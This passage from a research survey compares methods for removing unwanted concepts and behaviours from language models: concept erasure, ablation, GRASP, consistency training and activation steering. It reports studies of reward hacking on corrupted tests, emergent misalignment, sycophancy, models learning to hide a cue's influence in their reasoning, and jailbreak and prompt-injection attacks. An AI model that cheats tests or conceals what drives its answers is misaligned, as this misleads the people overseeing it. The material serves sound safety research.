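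The cue is also still readable. The remaining number is 0.46 or −0.46 when the features agree and 1.54 or −1.54 when they differ, so a later nonlinear layer can recover both features exactly and use the cue again. Even a linear classifier can detect the cue among examples with the same label. For positive examples, the number averages 0.06 when the cue is +1 and 1.14 when it is −1.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this conflict arises whenever a two-valued concept correlates with a two-valued label. Suppose an eraser makes the cue linearly unreadable within each label. The mean activation then depends only on the label, so the means for the two cue values differ by (0.95 − 0.05) times the difference between the means for the two labels. Making the cue linearly unreadable overall requires the label means to be equal, which removes all linear information about the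 label.

Their alternative removes the differences within each label. In the worked example, this deletes exactly *v* and leaves *r* with its full weight of 1.39. The method requires examples labelled for both the task and the concept.

The group's own concern was privacy in shared medical data. They erased signs of a chest tube from representations of X-rays used to diagnose a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although the erasure had looked safe because a classifier predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would have allowed. Erasing the signs separately within each diagnosis restored most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE.

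Some methods try to remove nonlinear information too. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to change a text's representation until a concept classifier does no better than chance, while a second network checks that the original representation can still be reconstructed. This raised the classification score (F1) by about 10 points on film reviews with a balanced mix of concepts, and by about 2 points on Yelp reviews. Unlike LEACE, *CURE* has no proof that the removal works against every classifier of a given type.

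Later layers may also recompute an erased concept from the remaining information. The LEACE paper therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser at each layer in turn, using activations already changed by the earlier erasers. Scrubbing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on this information, so scrubbing a broad concept can make a model's predictions much worse. The paper leaves open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

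### Ablation after training and during it

Developers can ablate a concept in a finished model and keep the projection on whenever they use it. They can also ablate the concept during fine-tuning and switch the projection off afterwards. The 60-degree case shows why the timing matters.

Suppose the model has already learned its weights of 1.39 and 2.94. Projecting out *v* subtracts half of *v* from the reliable feature's direction, and the later layer gives *v* a weight of 2.94. The score becomes (1.39 − 0.5 × 2.94)*r* = −0.08*r*. Because the multiplier is negative, the model now answers with the opposite of the reliable feature, and its accuracy is 20%.

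If the projection is in place from the start of training, the later layer learns a weight of 1.39 for the reliable feature and receives no gradient for reading *v*. Switching the projection off brings the cue back into the activations, but the later layer does not read it, and the model scores 80%.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced this second approach in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT. *Inoculation Adapters* describes a reimplementation:

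1. Generate answers to 512 prompts with a model that has the undesired trait. Run the original model on the same texts and subtract its activations at three layers.
2. Find the five directions in which these differences vary most at each layer (their principal components).
3. Show a language model the passages that activate each direction most strongly, and keep the directions it rates as relevant to the undesired trait.
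4. Fine-tune with these directions projected out, both when the model computes its answer and when training computes the gradients.
5. Remove the projection at deployment.

In the original method, the differences come from a model already fine-tuned on the mixed data, so developers have to train twice. The reimplementation used an adapter trained only on the undesired trait, to keep the desired trait out of the differences. On average over nine setups, the reimplementation performed worse than the best methods.

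In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared the two timings directly, using directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a cautious one. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations reflected the speaker described in the prompt.

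Fine-tuning on bad advice produced a model that gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Projecting out the persona directions during fine-tuning lowered the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. Projecting out the persona directions after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment. These directions seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it.

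The successful version also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so it must fall if the model becomes better behaved in every situation. Nadaf could not determine whether the projection had removed misalignment in particular or the ability to adopt any persona.

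Editing the finished model's weights worked even less well. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the matrices that write into the residual stream, then injected the persona into the activations at increasing strength. Misaligned answers became more likely at the same strength as in an unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what he found lay in the space the edit was meant to clear.

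Softer constraints during training may also wear off. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises selected features of a model's activations, identified with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separately interpretable parts. The penalty suppressed emergent misalignment during one pass through the data, but it gradually returned with longer training, even when the penalty was strong. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent the return, which suggests that the signal was taking another route through earlier layers. Adding newly discovered features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. Nadaf reports that the full projection, by contrast, kept working through a second pass.

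### GRASP: blocking new reliance on a concept

Ablating a concept during fine-tuning prevents the model from using it at all while it trains. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP (GRadient projection of Associated Spurious Patterns), which restricts how the weights may change but leaves the activations alone. The restriction is meant to stop the model from acquiring a new dependence on the concept.

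The method uses singular vectors. Any matrix of weight changes Δ*W* is a sum of simple parts σ*uv*ᵀ. Each part reads the input along one direction *v* and writes to the output along another direction *u*, with strength σ. GRASP treats the strongest part as the unwanted one:

1. Fine-tune a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way.
2. For each adapted matrix, find the top singular vectors *u* and *v* of Δ*W*. Keep them and discard the adapter.
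3. Train a new adapter from the beginning. At each step, replace the gradient *g* of each matrix with *g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*)*uv*ᵀ.

The last step holds *u*ᵀ*Wv* at its original value, at least approximately, and nobody has to label the unwanted concept. The model can still read *v* for other purposes, and any connection between *v* and *u* that existed before fine-tuning remains.

The justification begins with the split of each example's gradient into an unwanted part *S*ᵢ and a task part *T*ᵢ. It then makes three assumptions:

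- **The unwanted part is coherent.** Every example pushes the same way: *S*ᵢ = αᵢ*u*ₛ*v*ₛᵀ. Only the strength αᵢ varies, and it is always positive, with mean ᾱ.
- **The task is complex.** *T*ᵢ = *M* + ξᵢ, where *M* is common to all examples and ξᵢ is independent noise of typical size at most τ. *M* is spread about evenly over *m* singular directions, so none has a strength above ‖*M*‖/√*m*.
- **The unwanted association is surprising.** The original model does not expect the trait to accompany the task, so learning it produces large gradients. With *N* examples, ᾱ is much larger than both ‖*M*‖ and τ/√*N*.

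The first theorem states that ordinary fine-tuning then reveals the unwanted directions:

|*u*·*u*ₛ| × |*v*·*v*ₛ| ≥ 1 − 2‖*M*‖/(ᾱ√*m*) − O(τ/(ᾱ√*N*))

The left side is 1 when the top singular vectors match the unwanted directions perfectly. The last term shrinks as the dataset grows. If ᾱ is 1, ‖*M*‖ is 0.25 and the task has 25 directions, the left side is at least 0.90 minus that term.

The proof uses the fact that the top singular vectors maximise *u*ᵀΔ*Wv*. Their value must therefore be at least as large as the value at *u*ₛ and *v*ₛ, which sums the unwanted part of every example. The task and the noise can add only a little to either value, so the top singular vectors must lie close to the unwanted directions to reach a value that high.

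According to the second theorem, the projection removes nearly all of the unwanted part of later gradients and at most a fraction of order 1/√*m* of the shared task part. With *m* = 25 directions, that limit is about a fifth.

The worked example breaks the second assumption because its task has only one direction. Ordinary training gives weights of 1.39 on the reliable feature and 2.94 on the cue, so the top singular vector points mostly towards the cue but partly towards the reliable feature. Retraining without that direction gives weights of about 0.51 and −0.24. The model now follows the reliable feature and scores 80% in use, but it has also lost much of that feature's weight, and the cue counts slightly against the answer it suggests.

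### Three tests of GRASP

The first test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and 6,000 examples of insecure code. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. The task score is the share of 1,000 held-out coding prompts on which the model wrote vulnerable code. It was 39.9% before fine-tuning. For the labelled direction row, a judge sorted the ordinary model's answers into aligned and misaligned, and the researchers replaced GRASP's singular vectors with the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The CAFT rows give Casademunt and colleagues' results.

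| Training | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, incoherent answers filtered out | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | – | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | – | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| labelled direction, 1 epoch | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| labelled direction, 2 epochs | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
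| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

The fall from 59.1% to zero overstates the effect on coherent misbehaviour, since most of the answers behind the 59.1% were incoherent. The fairer comparison is 4.0% against zero. Even so, GRASP removed all the misalignment that this test detected and kept 98% of the ordinary model's task score. The test was narrow, with only eight questions, and it included no prompts written to resemble the code data, which had brought misalignment back in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

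With the labelled direction, misalignment was nearly gone after one epoch but returned after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute its return to the model finding new directions in which to encode the persona. The one-epoch model had also learned less of the task, so part of its good behaviour may be due to less training. At similar task scores (93.6% and 92.3% respectively), the labelled method left 3.3% of answers misaligned and GRASP left none. A direction that separates good answers from bad ones may not be the one through which training changes the weights.

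Nadaf's experiments support this distinction. Blocking weight updates along the persona directions found in the activations had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the block. Nadaf then took directions from the weight changes of models that had already become misaligned, which is closer to GRASP's method. Blocking these lowered the misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%, far less than GRASP achieved, and weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that Nadaf's fine-tuning changed two types of matrix, while GRASP found separate directions for all 448 adapted matrices in the coding model.

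The second test trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The task was to give such advice when asked medical questions, scored from 0 to 5, without misbehaving elsewhere. Both ablation methods used directions from GRASP's singular vectors.

| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers filtered out | Task score |
|---|---|---|
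| ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| ablation in use | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without lowering the task score. Ablation at inference reduced it slightly more, but the model refused to answer 65 of 800 general questions and lost much of its task score. Ablation during fine-tuning left more misalignment than GRASP but had the best task score.

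For the third test, the researchers trained the same small model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance. About 70% leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. The researchers then had the model continue texts on subjects such as immigration and gun control, and rated the financial substance of its advice from 0 to 5.

| Model | Right-leaning score | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|
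| before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| ablation during fine-tuning | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| ablation in use | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the political drift by more than half, from 0.137 to 0.061. The model trained with it gave better advice than the other fine-tuned models, though all of them gave worse advice than the model did before fine-tuning. GRASP may have done best partly because it changed the model less overall. The part of the update it blocks contained 63% of the variance of the ordinary weight change. Blocking an equally large but unrelated part would test this explanation. The explanation cannot account for the insecure-code result, because the model learned nearly the whole task in that experiment.

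### How far the assumptions reach

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets in which their assumptions were plausible. They also checked for a gap between the strongest part of the weight change and the next. In the medical and political tests, the strongest part was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as large as the second, respectively. This supports the idea of one dominant direction, though a factor of two or three is at the low end of what "much larger" could mean. A version of the theorem covers traits with several directions, but it also requires a clear gap after the last of them.

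A gap shows that something dominates the update, but it doesn't show whether that thing is unwanted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in a consistent way, even on unrelated web text. Adding this shift to the activations made the models write about their training topic, such as stocks or baking. The researchers attribute the shift to concepts shared by all the training examples. Developers may want to teach a shared concept. For example, if every answer in a dataset is harmful and in French, both traits are coherent, and GRASP has no rule for choosing between them.

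Many unwanted cues are also too rare to dominate. Only about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples taught it to deny that famous people had invented things. Their contribution ᾱ would be tiny when averaged over the whole dataset, and the top singular vectors would probably represent something else. When the assumptions fail, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the algorithm still blocks whatever direction comes first. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the top singular vectors and judging whether they represent something worth removing, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

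All three tests used LoRA adapters, but the type of fine-tuning also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. LoRA moved the model's activations towards a misaligned persona and made 3.4% of its answers misaligned. Full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly away from that persona, and only 0.3% of answers were misaligned. With openly harmful data such as bad medical advice, however, full fine-tuning also caused broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers. The direction that dominates a LoRA update may therefore not dominate in full fine-tuning, even on the same data.

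## Is it better to train matching answers or matching activations?

Concept ablation and GRASP both block a particular direction, while consistency training uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only a question or request, and the wrapped prompt adds a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Developers train the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the clean one. The pairs resemble counterfactual examples, but the training target is the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt instead of a human label.

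The training can match either the model's answers or its activations. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests both on the same pairs, an unusually direct comparison of correcting data with correcting internals.

### The two losses

Answer matching, formally called bias-augmented consistency training, is ordinary fine-tuning on data that the model writes itself. The model first answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of that answer, *y*, after the wrapped prompt:

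loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | wrapped prompt, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y*ₜ is the answer's *t*th token.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method because GPT-3.5 would write plausible arguments for whichever answer a prompt favoured. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 prompts in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. Training cut this effect to 3 points, an 86% reduction. For eight kinds of cue absent from the training data, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, a 37% reduction. A control model trained on its own answers to prompts without a cue still showed effects of 16 and 38 points, so most of the improvement came from pairing those answers with the cue.

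Activation matching, or activation consistency training, is the method that Irpan and colleagues added. Its loss compares the residual stream *h* at token *t* and layer *l*:

loss = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*ₜₗ(wrapped prompt) − sg(*h*⁰ₜₗ(clean prompt))‖²

The superscript 0 marks the model before training. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the clean activations as constants, so training can lower the loss only by changing the wrapped activations. If the clean activations could change too, the model could also lower the loss by processing clean prompts as if they contained the cue, or by making all its activations alike.

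The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because the cue's own tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt and early attempts to match every position made training unstable. If the cue comes first, the shared ending includes the whole question, and the cue can still affect the activations there because each token draws on the tokens before it. If an attacker adds text at the end, the prompts may share little more than the markers that close the user's turn, which weakens the method.

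In the worked example, a clean prompt omits the cue, so the score is 1.39*r* and the model gives the reliable feature's answer 80% of the time. Training the model to give the same answers when the cue is present lowers the cue's weight to zero, whichever answer the cue favors. Activation matching has the same effect because it changes *ra* + *cv* back to *ra*. Neither method requires correct labels, but both leave the model relying on any cue that remains in the clean prompt, such as an unnoticed copy of *c*.

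### What patching suggested

Before training any weights this way, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea with activation patching. In this technique, researchers overwrite activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observe how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

The researchers saved Gemma 2 2B's activations on clean multiple-choice questions and patched them in while the model processed the wrapped versions. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without patching, 65% when only layer 20 was patched, and 86% when every layer was patched at every prompt token. These results suggested that training a model to match activations could work, and that the matching should cover all layers.

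Activation matching trains the weights to produce the activations that patching inserts directly. On this model it reached only 64.0%, compared with 86% for full patching. One likely reason is that patching covered every token in the prompt, while training covered only the shared ending.

### Nearly equal on sycophancy

For the main sycophancy test, the researchers trained five models on questions where the user favours a wrong answer, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. They then tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with and without the user suggesting a wrong answer.

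| Model | Avoids sycophancy: untrained | Answer matching | Activation matching | Exam accuracy: untrained | Answer matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
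| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Irpan and colleagues say that matching answers and matching activations work equally well against sycophancy, and the results on the four Gemma models fit this. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, matching activations produced no clear improvement and lowered exam accuracy by 2.5 points.

It also mattered that the answers came from the model itself. Training Gemini on answers that the older GPT-3.5 had written for the same kind of data lowered Gemini's exam accuracy to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic.

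### A large gap on jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. The training attacks included role-play, text added before or after the request, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

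The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two sets of attacks and two sets of benign requests. Preference training rewards the model for favouring its clean answer over its wrapped one.

| Training | Successful attacks | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| answer matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
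| preference training | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% | 85.1% |

Answer matching blocked far more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. The harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate would be lower in ordinary use. There were only 191 of them, so the difference between 75.5% and 88.3% is rather uncertain. The researchers also did not add training data to discourage needless refusals, as developers normally would.

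Answer matching blocked more attacks than activation matching on all four Gemma models. On one of the two attack sets, it lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%, while activation matching lowered it to 56.3%. But activation matching changed how often the Gemma models answered benign requests by less than three percentage points. It may suit developers who want a modest improvement with few side effects.

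Irpan and colleagues found that a model can be trained to have consistent activations, but that this was at best only slightly better than training it to match answers. They had expected that activation matching would either be too hard to train or, because it constrains the computation more directly, work much better.

### Do the methods change the model differently?

Training a model to match answers changes its weights differently from training it to match activations. In an experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, answer matching increased the distance between activations on clean and wrapped prompts, and activation matching hardly reduced the answer loss. The model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both prompts without processing them in the same way.

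Combining the two methods on Gemini gave almost the same result as answer matching alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the answer loss dominated, since they had multiplied the activation loss by only 0.0001. The methods have different effects, so they might still complement each other if the losses were better balanced, but this run is little evidence either way.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the finding about the two losses. It also combined pairs of consistency methods, by alternating batches and by running one method after the other. On three models, the best combinations matched the better single method but rarely beat it. Both methods in each pair match internals, so none of the combinations included answer matching.

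The same group measured the average change each method made to Gemma 3 4B's activations. Activation matching and two related methods, which match attention patterns or the activations inside a layer, changed the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 in a middle layer. Answer matching changed the activations in a direction unrelated to those directions, and partly opposed to them in a later layer.

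Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that four consistency methods all weakened a cue's influence on the answer, but none removed the route by which the cue reached it. They examined a few attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that already carried the cue to the answer before consistency training. After training with each method, they replaced these heads' activations with those from the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while doing the same to random heads corrected at most 12%.

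These findings are compatible because methods can weaken the same route in different places. Most of the correction from activation matching came from layers before these heads. Answer matching showed a similar pattern in the smaller of two models, but in Llama 3.1 8B about a quarter of its correction came from later layers.

### Later comparisons disagree about the winner

Gautam and colleagues repeated the sycophancy comparison on five open models, and activation matching worked much better. On average, 78% of the cue's original effect remained after answer matching and 4% after activation matching. On Gemma 3 4B, answer matching barely reduced the cue's effect, although the two methods had tied on that model in the 2025 experiment. Gautam and colleagues used different data and trained small LoRA adapters instead of the full attention weights, so the tie may depend on how well developers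 tune answer matching.

Gupta and colleagues used both methods to train models on the same 1,213 questions. Answer matching removed more of the trained cue's influence in Gemma 2 2B, but activation matching removed more in Llama 3.1 8B.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) also reports a different jailbreak result. Shah and colleagues trained five models that reason in writing before answering, using about 100 jailbreak pairs for each, whereas Irpan and colleagues had turned this reasoning off in Gemini. Both methods worked against a fixed set of attacks, but activation matching held up better on most models against a second language model trained specifically to break the defence.

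Shah and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. On GPT-OSS-20B, answer matching was better against one fixed set of attacks, with 4.4% succeeding compared with 29.6% for activation matching. Activation matching was better against the trained attacker, with 37.0% of attacks succeeding compared with 57.4% for answer matching. Phi-4-reasoning was an exception. Answer matching left it more robust than activation matching did, but also much worse at its ordinary tasks.

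The reason may be that the two losses act on different tokens. Answer matching trains on the whole written reasoning, whereas activation matching in this experiment covered about six tokens just before the reasoning began. To test this, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply. The models trained by answer matching often complied too, while those trained by activation matching still refused.

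Newer defences against prompt injection still train the model to match answers, but they change what it has to match. In *SecOPD* (2026), the model answers the attacked input, and a frozen copy scores each token of that answer as if the input had been clean. *RAISED* (2026) trains agents to reproduce a frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of a single recorded answer. It also trains on clean inputs to limit unintended changes.

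Activation matching has little to match for some faults. In a prefill attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, so the difference is in the response rather than the prompt. Gautam and colleagues found that these attacks raised compliance with harmful requests by 44 percentage points before training, by zero after answer matching, and by 65 points after activation matching.

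They also used answer matching to repair inoculated models, whose bad behaviour can return when someone restores the training prompt. They used the ordinary prompt as the clean prompt and the inoculation prompt as the wrapped one. On the dangerous sports advice dataset, three models had given misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time under the restored prompt. Training each model on at most 200 of its own answers reduced this rate to close to zero, and to at most 3% for paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt. On two other datasets, a strong general request for malice still produced some misaligned answers.

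### Ignoring a cue that is right

Both losses are lowest when the model ignores the cue completely, even though cues are sometimes correct. Suppose the user's suggestion in the worked example were right 90% of the time. The best weight for it would then be 2.20, and a model that followed the suggestion would score 90%. Consistency training would set that weight to zero, and the model would score 80%.

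Gupta and colleagues measured this drawback on questions that the models got wrong without help. Before training, the models followed both correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time. All four consistency methods reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. Using the true labels to choose the training answers did not make answer matching selective, and mostly weakened its effect on both kinds of suggestion.

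Answer matching can also teach a model to hide a cue's influence. The clean answer never mentions the cue, so training penalises any mention of it in the wrapped answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a cue still changed the model's answer after training. In two models, the written reasoning in these cases mentioned the cue much less often than before training.

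Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model chooses the suggested answer. If the model does so in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it, each response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and each of the others gets 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. The rest of the response does not affect the reward. Rate matching reduced the influence of unfamiliar cues at least as much as answer matching did, and the models mostly kept mentioning those cues. It needed only 64 training questions, but 128 sampled responses to each version of every question.

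### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training extends the model's behaviour on clean prompts to wrapped ones, so it can also spread bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on models they had first trained to misbehave. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each fault over 20 runs per method. The spurious cue was a mention of ambience in restaurant reviews.

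| Fault before consistency training | Answer matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| reliance on a spurious cue | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The decreases in the first two rows were consistent across runs, as was the increase in sycophancy after activation matching. The other three results varied too much between runs to be reliable. The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the training targets contained sycophancy too. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking fell because it varied more between prompts.

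Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem on jailbreaks by discarding pairs in which the model already complied with the plain request. To apply this filter, someone has to define a good answer to the clean prompt. People also have to choose the clean prompts and the cues to add to them, so the method needs no labels but still depends on someone suspecting the right cue.

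## What does activation steering correct, and what else does it change?

Activation steering adds a fixed vector directly to a model's activations, either when the model is in use or only during fine-tuning, whereas activation matching trains the model to produce certain activations.

### Making a steering vector

Many recent experiments follow a recipe that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in *Persona Vectors* (2025):

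1. Write some instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model grades the answers, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that show the intended behaviour.
3. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of these answers. The steering vector *v* is the mean with the trait minus the mean without it.
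4. Choose a layer and a strength α, and add α*v* to the activations there. A negative α weakens the trait.

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying several and keeping the one where steering has the largest effect. The best layer is often near the middle of the network, such as layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

The strength, α, is harder to choose, because adding too little of the vector changes nothing and adding too much garbles the text. The same α can also be weak in one model and strong in another, since their activations differ in length. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length, such as 0.1.

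A steering vector can work without being exact. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo 3 7B as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The earliest ones still steered the finished model, although their cosine similarity with vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. A vector that only partly overlaps with a trait can therefore change that trait, even when nobody intended it.

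### What a constant can correct

In the worked example, *v* carries the cue, and the later layer multiplies it by 2.94. Adding 0.68*v* to the activations raises every score by 2:

| Reliable feature | Cue | Score before | Score after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 4.3 | 6.3 | + |
| + | − | −1.6 | 0.4 | + |
| − | + | 1.6 | 3.6 | + |
| − | − | −4.3 | −2.3 | − |

Steering changes only the second row's answer, where the model now follows the reliable feature. In the third row it still follows the cue. Accuracy in use rises from 50% to 65% (90% on positive cases and 40% on negative ones), compared with 80% when the cue is removed. No other constant does better, since a shift below 1.6 changes no answers and one above 4.3 makes every answer positive. The cue's weight stays at 2.94 throughout.

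Real networks are less clear-cut because their later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the cue's reading is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and a later unit passes the reading on only if it is above zero. Subtracting *v* lowers these readings to 0 and −1, so the unit passes on nothing in either case, and steering works as well as removal. Nonlinearity can also do harm. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that strong steering can move activations outside the range that later layers received in training, which may make the output incoherent.

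### Steering a model in use

Steering a model while it runs doesn't change its weights, so the trait returns as soon as someone runs the model without the vector. Steering can work well while the vector is on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on programming problems with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the uncorrupted originals.

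The researchers compared ordinary addition with activation capping, which acts only when the reading along *v* exceeds a threshold τ:

*h* → *h* − max(0, *v*·*h* − τ)*v*

Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of problems solved. Adding a vector optimised to reduce cheating eliminated it, with 82% of the original problems solved. A written instruction not to cheat reduced cheating to 2%, so steering had no clear advantage on this test, though Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to weaken over long tasks.

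The change that capping makes depends on the input, so capping can alter how much a cue matters, unlike adding a constant. In the worked example, a cap at zero halves the difference between the two cue values, though accuracy is again 65%. Concept ablation goes further by setting the reading to zero on every input.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) shows how sensitive cheating can be to steering strength. On one task, adding a vector that represents a task going badly raised the rate of reward hacking from 41% to 75% at a strength of 0.125 and to 87% at 0.25. Beyond 0.25 in either direction, steering began to impair the model. Within that range, the vector mainly affected how long the model kept trying honest fixes, and had less effect on whether it judged the task possible. At −0.25, when the model didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest attempts until it reached the limit. Steering against this vector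 therefore reduces cheating partly by making the model more persistent, which could waste time on an impossible task.

### How reliable is the effect?

Steering can improve a model's responses on average while making them worse on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets of two-choice questions. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the answer showing the target trait changed as they increased the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, the preference fell on almost half of the questions, although steering was meant to raise it.

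The steering vectors partly encoded cues other than the intended trait. In some datasets, steering worked better when the answer showing the trait was labeled B, and in others when it was labeled A, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when making the vectors. Some vectors also worked poorly when the prompt contained an added instruction.

Braun looked for signs that steering would be unreliable in 36 similar datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the trait separated clearly along *v*. Developers can check both before steering. Changing how the prompts presented the trait helped less. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors with different directions but similar performance.

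These two studies used older models and one-letter or one-word answers, so their failure rates may not apply to current models writing at length. But the choice of model and layer still matters. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models and found that their effectiveness varied substantially. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found large differences between layers and between token positions.

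### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait's vector only during fine-tuning, so nobody has to keep an intervention switched on afterwards.

A small calculation shows how the steering strength, ε, affects what the model learns. Suppose fitting the data requires a total reading of 1 along the trait's direction. The model's own reading, *a*, starts at 0, and the vector adds ε to it during training. If the loss is (*a* + ε − 1)², training moves *a* to 1 − ε. Without the vector, the model learns the trait fully and *a* ends at 1. With ε = 1, the vector supplies the whole reading, so *a* stays at 0. With ε = 2, the total starts 1 too high, so training lowers *a* to −1.

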